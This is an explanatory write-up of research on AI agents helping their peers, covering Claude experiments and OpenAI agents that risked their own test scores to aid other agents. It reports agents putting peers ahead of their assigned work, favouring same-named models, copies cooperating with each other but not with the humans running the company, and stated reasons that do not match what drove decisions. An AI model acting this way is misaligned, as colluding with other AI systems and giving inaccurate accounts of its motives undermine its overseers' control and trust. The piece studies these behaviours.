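Some of the figures don't measure willingness to help. Grok never comforted its peer on the forum, but it spent those sessions repeating idle status messages and hardly engaged with anyone. Comforting another model can also help with the task. In 91% of the episodes in which a model comforted its insulted subagent, it also told the subagent to ignore the remarks, which would help get the code finished.

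### What changed Claude's behavior

Cassel and colleagues then varied one factor at a time for Claude:

| Change | Result | Does altruism predict it? | Does role-play? | Do task incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in leaves 200 conversations unreviewed instead of none | Stepped in 18% of the time, down from 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A peer expresses extreme distress instead of none | Replied 100% of the time, up from 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
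| The subject of an experiment is a larger model | Voiced more concern (rank correlation 0.86) | Yes, if Claude thinks larger models are likelier to have welfare | Yes | No |
| The recipient's label is "Claude" instead of "GPT-5.5" | Gave money 55% of the time, up from 21% | Not by itself | Yes | Only if the label suggests a shared goal |

In three of the six conversations tested, Claude, acting as a monitor of abusive conversations, always stepped in when this left at most one other conversation unreviewed, and did so about half the time when it left 30. In the other three, it stepped in at least 80% of the time, however many conversations this left unreviewed. Stepping in left monitoring work unfinished, and the neglected conversations might also have contained agents in need of help. An altruist, a conscientious moderator and a model doing its job would all take that into account, so the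 result doesn't distinguish between them.

In the distress test, Claude had just enough time to finish its own task when a peer posted one of five messages about a difficult proof, each more distressed than the last. Claude replied to the first three at most 1.3% of the time, to the fourth 94.7% of the time and to the fifth every time. A model concerned only with its own task would have kept working, so this is the study's best evidence that task incentives don't explain Claude's behavior.

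This evidence is less useful for separating altruism from role-play, because a model playing a kind character would also respond to a plea for help. The two most distressed messages also mentioned being stuck for hours, so they conveyed a greater need for practical help as well as more emotion. Each trial ended with Claude's first action, before Claude could lose anything. In the full-length sessions with a live peer, Claude comforted or praised the peer 15% of the time and offered help 3% of the time.

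When asked to build experiments that might distress one of 66 open models, Claude voiced more concern about larger models and more often protected them, for instance by giving them a way to quit. Once a model's size was known, its score on a standard knowledge test did not help predict Claude's response. When a user wanted to deceive a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

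Someone who believes that larger models are more likely to suffer would show this pattern, but so would a character drawn from human writing about AI minds. Claude also gives up little by offering such protections, so they are signs of concern rather than sacrifices. They depended on the user's wording, too. In one of the experiments, Claude voiced concern 38% of the time when the user gave no motive and 98% of the time when the user mentioned AI welfare, although the experiment would have treated its subject the same way in both cases.

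Over all settings, Claude showed apparent regard for Claude models 48% of the time and for other models 36% of the time. To find out why, the researchers switched labels in the purchasing task, so that Claude sometimes dealt with GPT-5.5 under Claude's name and with Claude under GPT-5.5's name. The label made a large difference, but the recipient's actual identity made almost none. Actual Claude recipients received money in 36.9% of sessions and actual GPT-5.5 recipients in 38.8%.

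The recipient needed the money equally under either label, so concern for its welfare isn't enough to explain the difference, but loyalty to a group might be. In some reasoning summaries, Claude treated the other agent as a copy of itself, and giving to oneself isn't altruism. The preference was also inconsistent. In the monitoring task, Claude at first seemed to favor agents with its own name, but a larger run found a gap of less than 3 percentage points.

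The clearest evidence for role-play is that Claude's behavior changed with its job description. In the testing-capacity task, Claude almost always gave when it was a steward responsible for every agent's results, and almost never when it was responsible only for its own service.

### How far do stated reasons count?

The label experiment also tests Claude's explanations. Claude usually cited efficiency when it gave money to a recipient with its own name, and its own task when it kept the money from a recipient with another name. But the gain in efficiency from giving was the same under both labels, so switching them would have made no difference if efficiency had been the whole reason.

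Private reasoning can be more informative than public messages. In 40 further sessions of the testing-capacity task between two Claude agents, the recipient's identity came up in the giver's reasoning summaries in 21 sessions but in its visible messages in only one. The summaries leave out parts of the original reasoning, so a motive they don't mention may still have been present.

Selfish-sounding reasons need the same caution as kind ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other at no cost. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the environment had no market. Such language was consistent enough across runs to suggest that it reflected something about the decisions. But GPT-4.1 Mini rarely used it and still did badly, because it lacked the skill to cooperate well.

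A model's stated reason for helping is most useful as a prediction that researchers can test. If a model says it helped because a peer was distressed, researchers can remove the distress, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model still helps. Stated reasons can also show that a model noticed a change, which is hard to establish with an agent in Cleanup, but they can't by themselves show that the model acted on it.

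### Why risk one's own score?

In summer 2026, some OpenAI agents risked their own test scores to help other agents. Cassel and colleagues note that METR, an outside evaluator, investigated and described a general inclination to help peers, but that the reason for it is disputed.

One possibility is that the agents had trained on a shared group reward. Suppose each of five agents receives the sum of all five scores. An agent that gives up a 40% chance of passing, and thereby raises each of the other four agents' chances by 15 percentage points, changes the expected sum by

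−0.4 + 4 × 0.15 = +0.2

Training would reinforce this sacrifice. The agent might then repeat it in a test that scores each agent separately, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. If this explanation is correct, the agent will sacrifice more when the expected benefit to the group is larger.

OpenAI's agents may differ from others in this respect. Anthropic reports that current agents work well with agents they can use like tools, but have trouble treating each other as lasting peers. That contrast only weakly supports the shared-reward explanation, since companies' models differ in many other ways. Training without a shared reward can also produce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, got higher group payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

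The agents may have been following instructions rather than acting from altruism. Training rewards language models for following instructions in their input, and a request from another agent can look like part of the task. If that explains the sacrifices, agents should sacrifice more when others press them harder, even when doing so helps the group little.

Or the agents may have had little to lose. A commenter on the forum post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that the agents that made sacrifices believed they would fail anyway. If an agent's chance of passing has fallen from 40% to 2%, it gives up very little by helping. It still needs some reason to help, but a slight inclination would be enough.

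The post itself proposes a selfish reason. Suppose ten agents draw lots, and the loser gives up a 50% chance of passing so that each of the others gains 20 percentage points. Before the draw, each agent expects to gain

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13

A selfish agent would therefore agree to the plan in advance. But once it had lost the draw, it would do better to back out, unless something held it to the plan. The author later accepted that common training methods tend to favor backing out, and no longer considered the sacrifices easy to predict.

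*Liquid intelligence*, another post, points out that the agents were copies of the same models, and an agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy of itself has a strong incentive to cooperate. It also argues against the idea that the agents were acting on values learned from people, because they cooperated with each other but not with the humans running the company.

Stated reasons alone can't settle this, since an agent may mention the group's benefit, a peer's request and its own poor prospects all at once. Researchers would have to vary these separately:

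| Explanation | Sacrifice would help more peers, and nobody asks for it | Peers demand a sacrifice that helps nobody | The agent learns that its own score is still worth protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared group reward | Sacrifices more | Refuses | Sacrifices only if the group gains more than it loses |
| Following instructions | No change | Complies | Complies if asked |
| Little left to lose | Little change | May comply | Stops |
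| Altruism | Sacrifices more | Refuses | Sacrifices if the others gain enough |

OpenAI could also retrain similar agents without a shared reward, if it used one, and see whether they still learn to make sacrifices.

The table lists nearly the same predictions for altruism and for a shared group reward. Both explanations could be true, because training on a group's results might be how an agent came to care about its peers. Researchers could distinguish concern for peers from concern for their scores by guaranteeing every peer's score and then letting one peer ask for relief from a stream of insults. Helping would lower the agent's own score without raising anyone else's, so an agent that had learned only to raise the group's total would have no reason to help.
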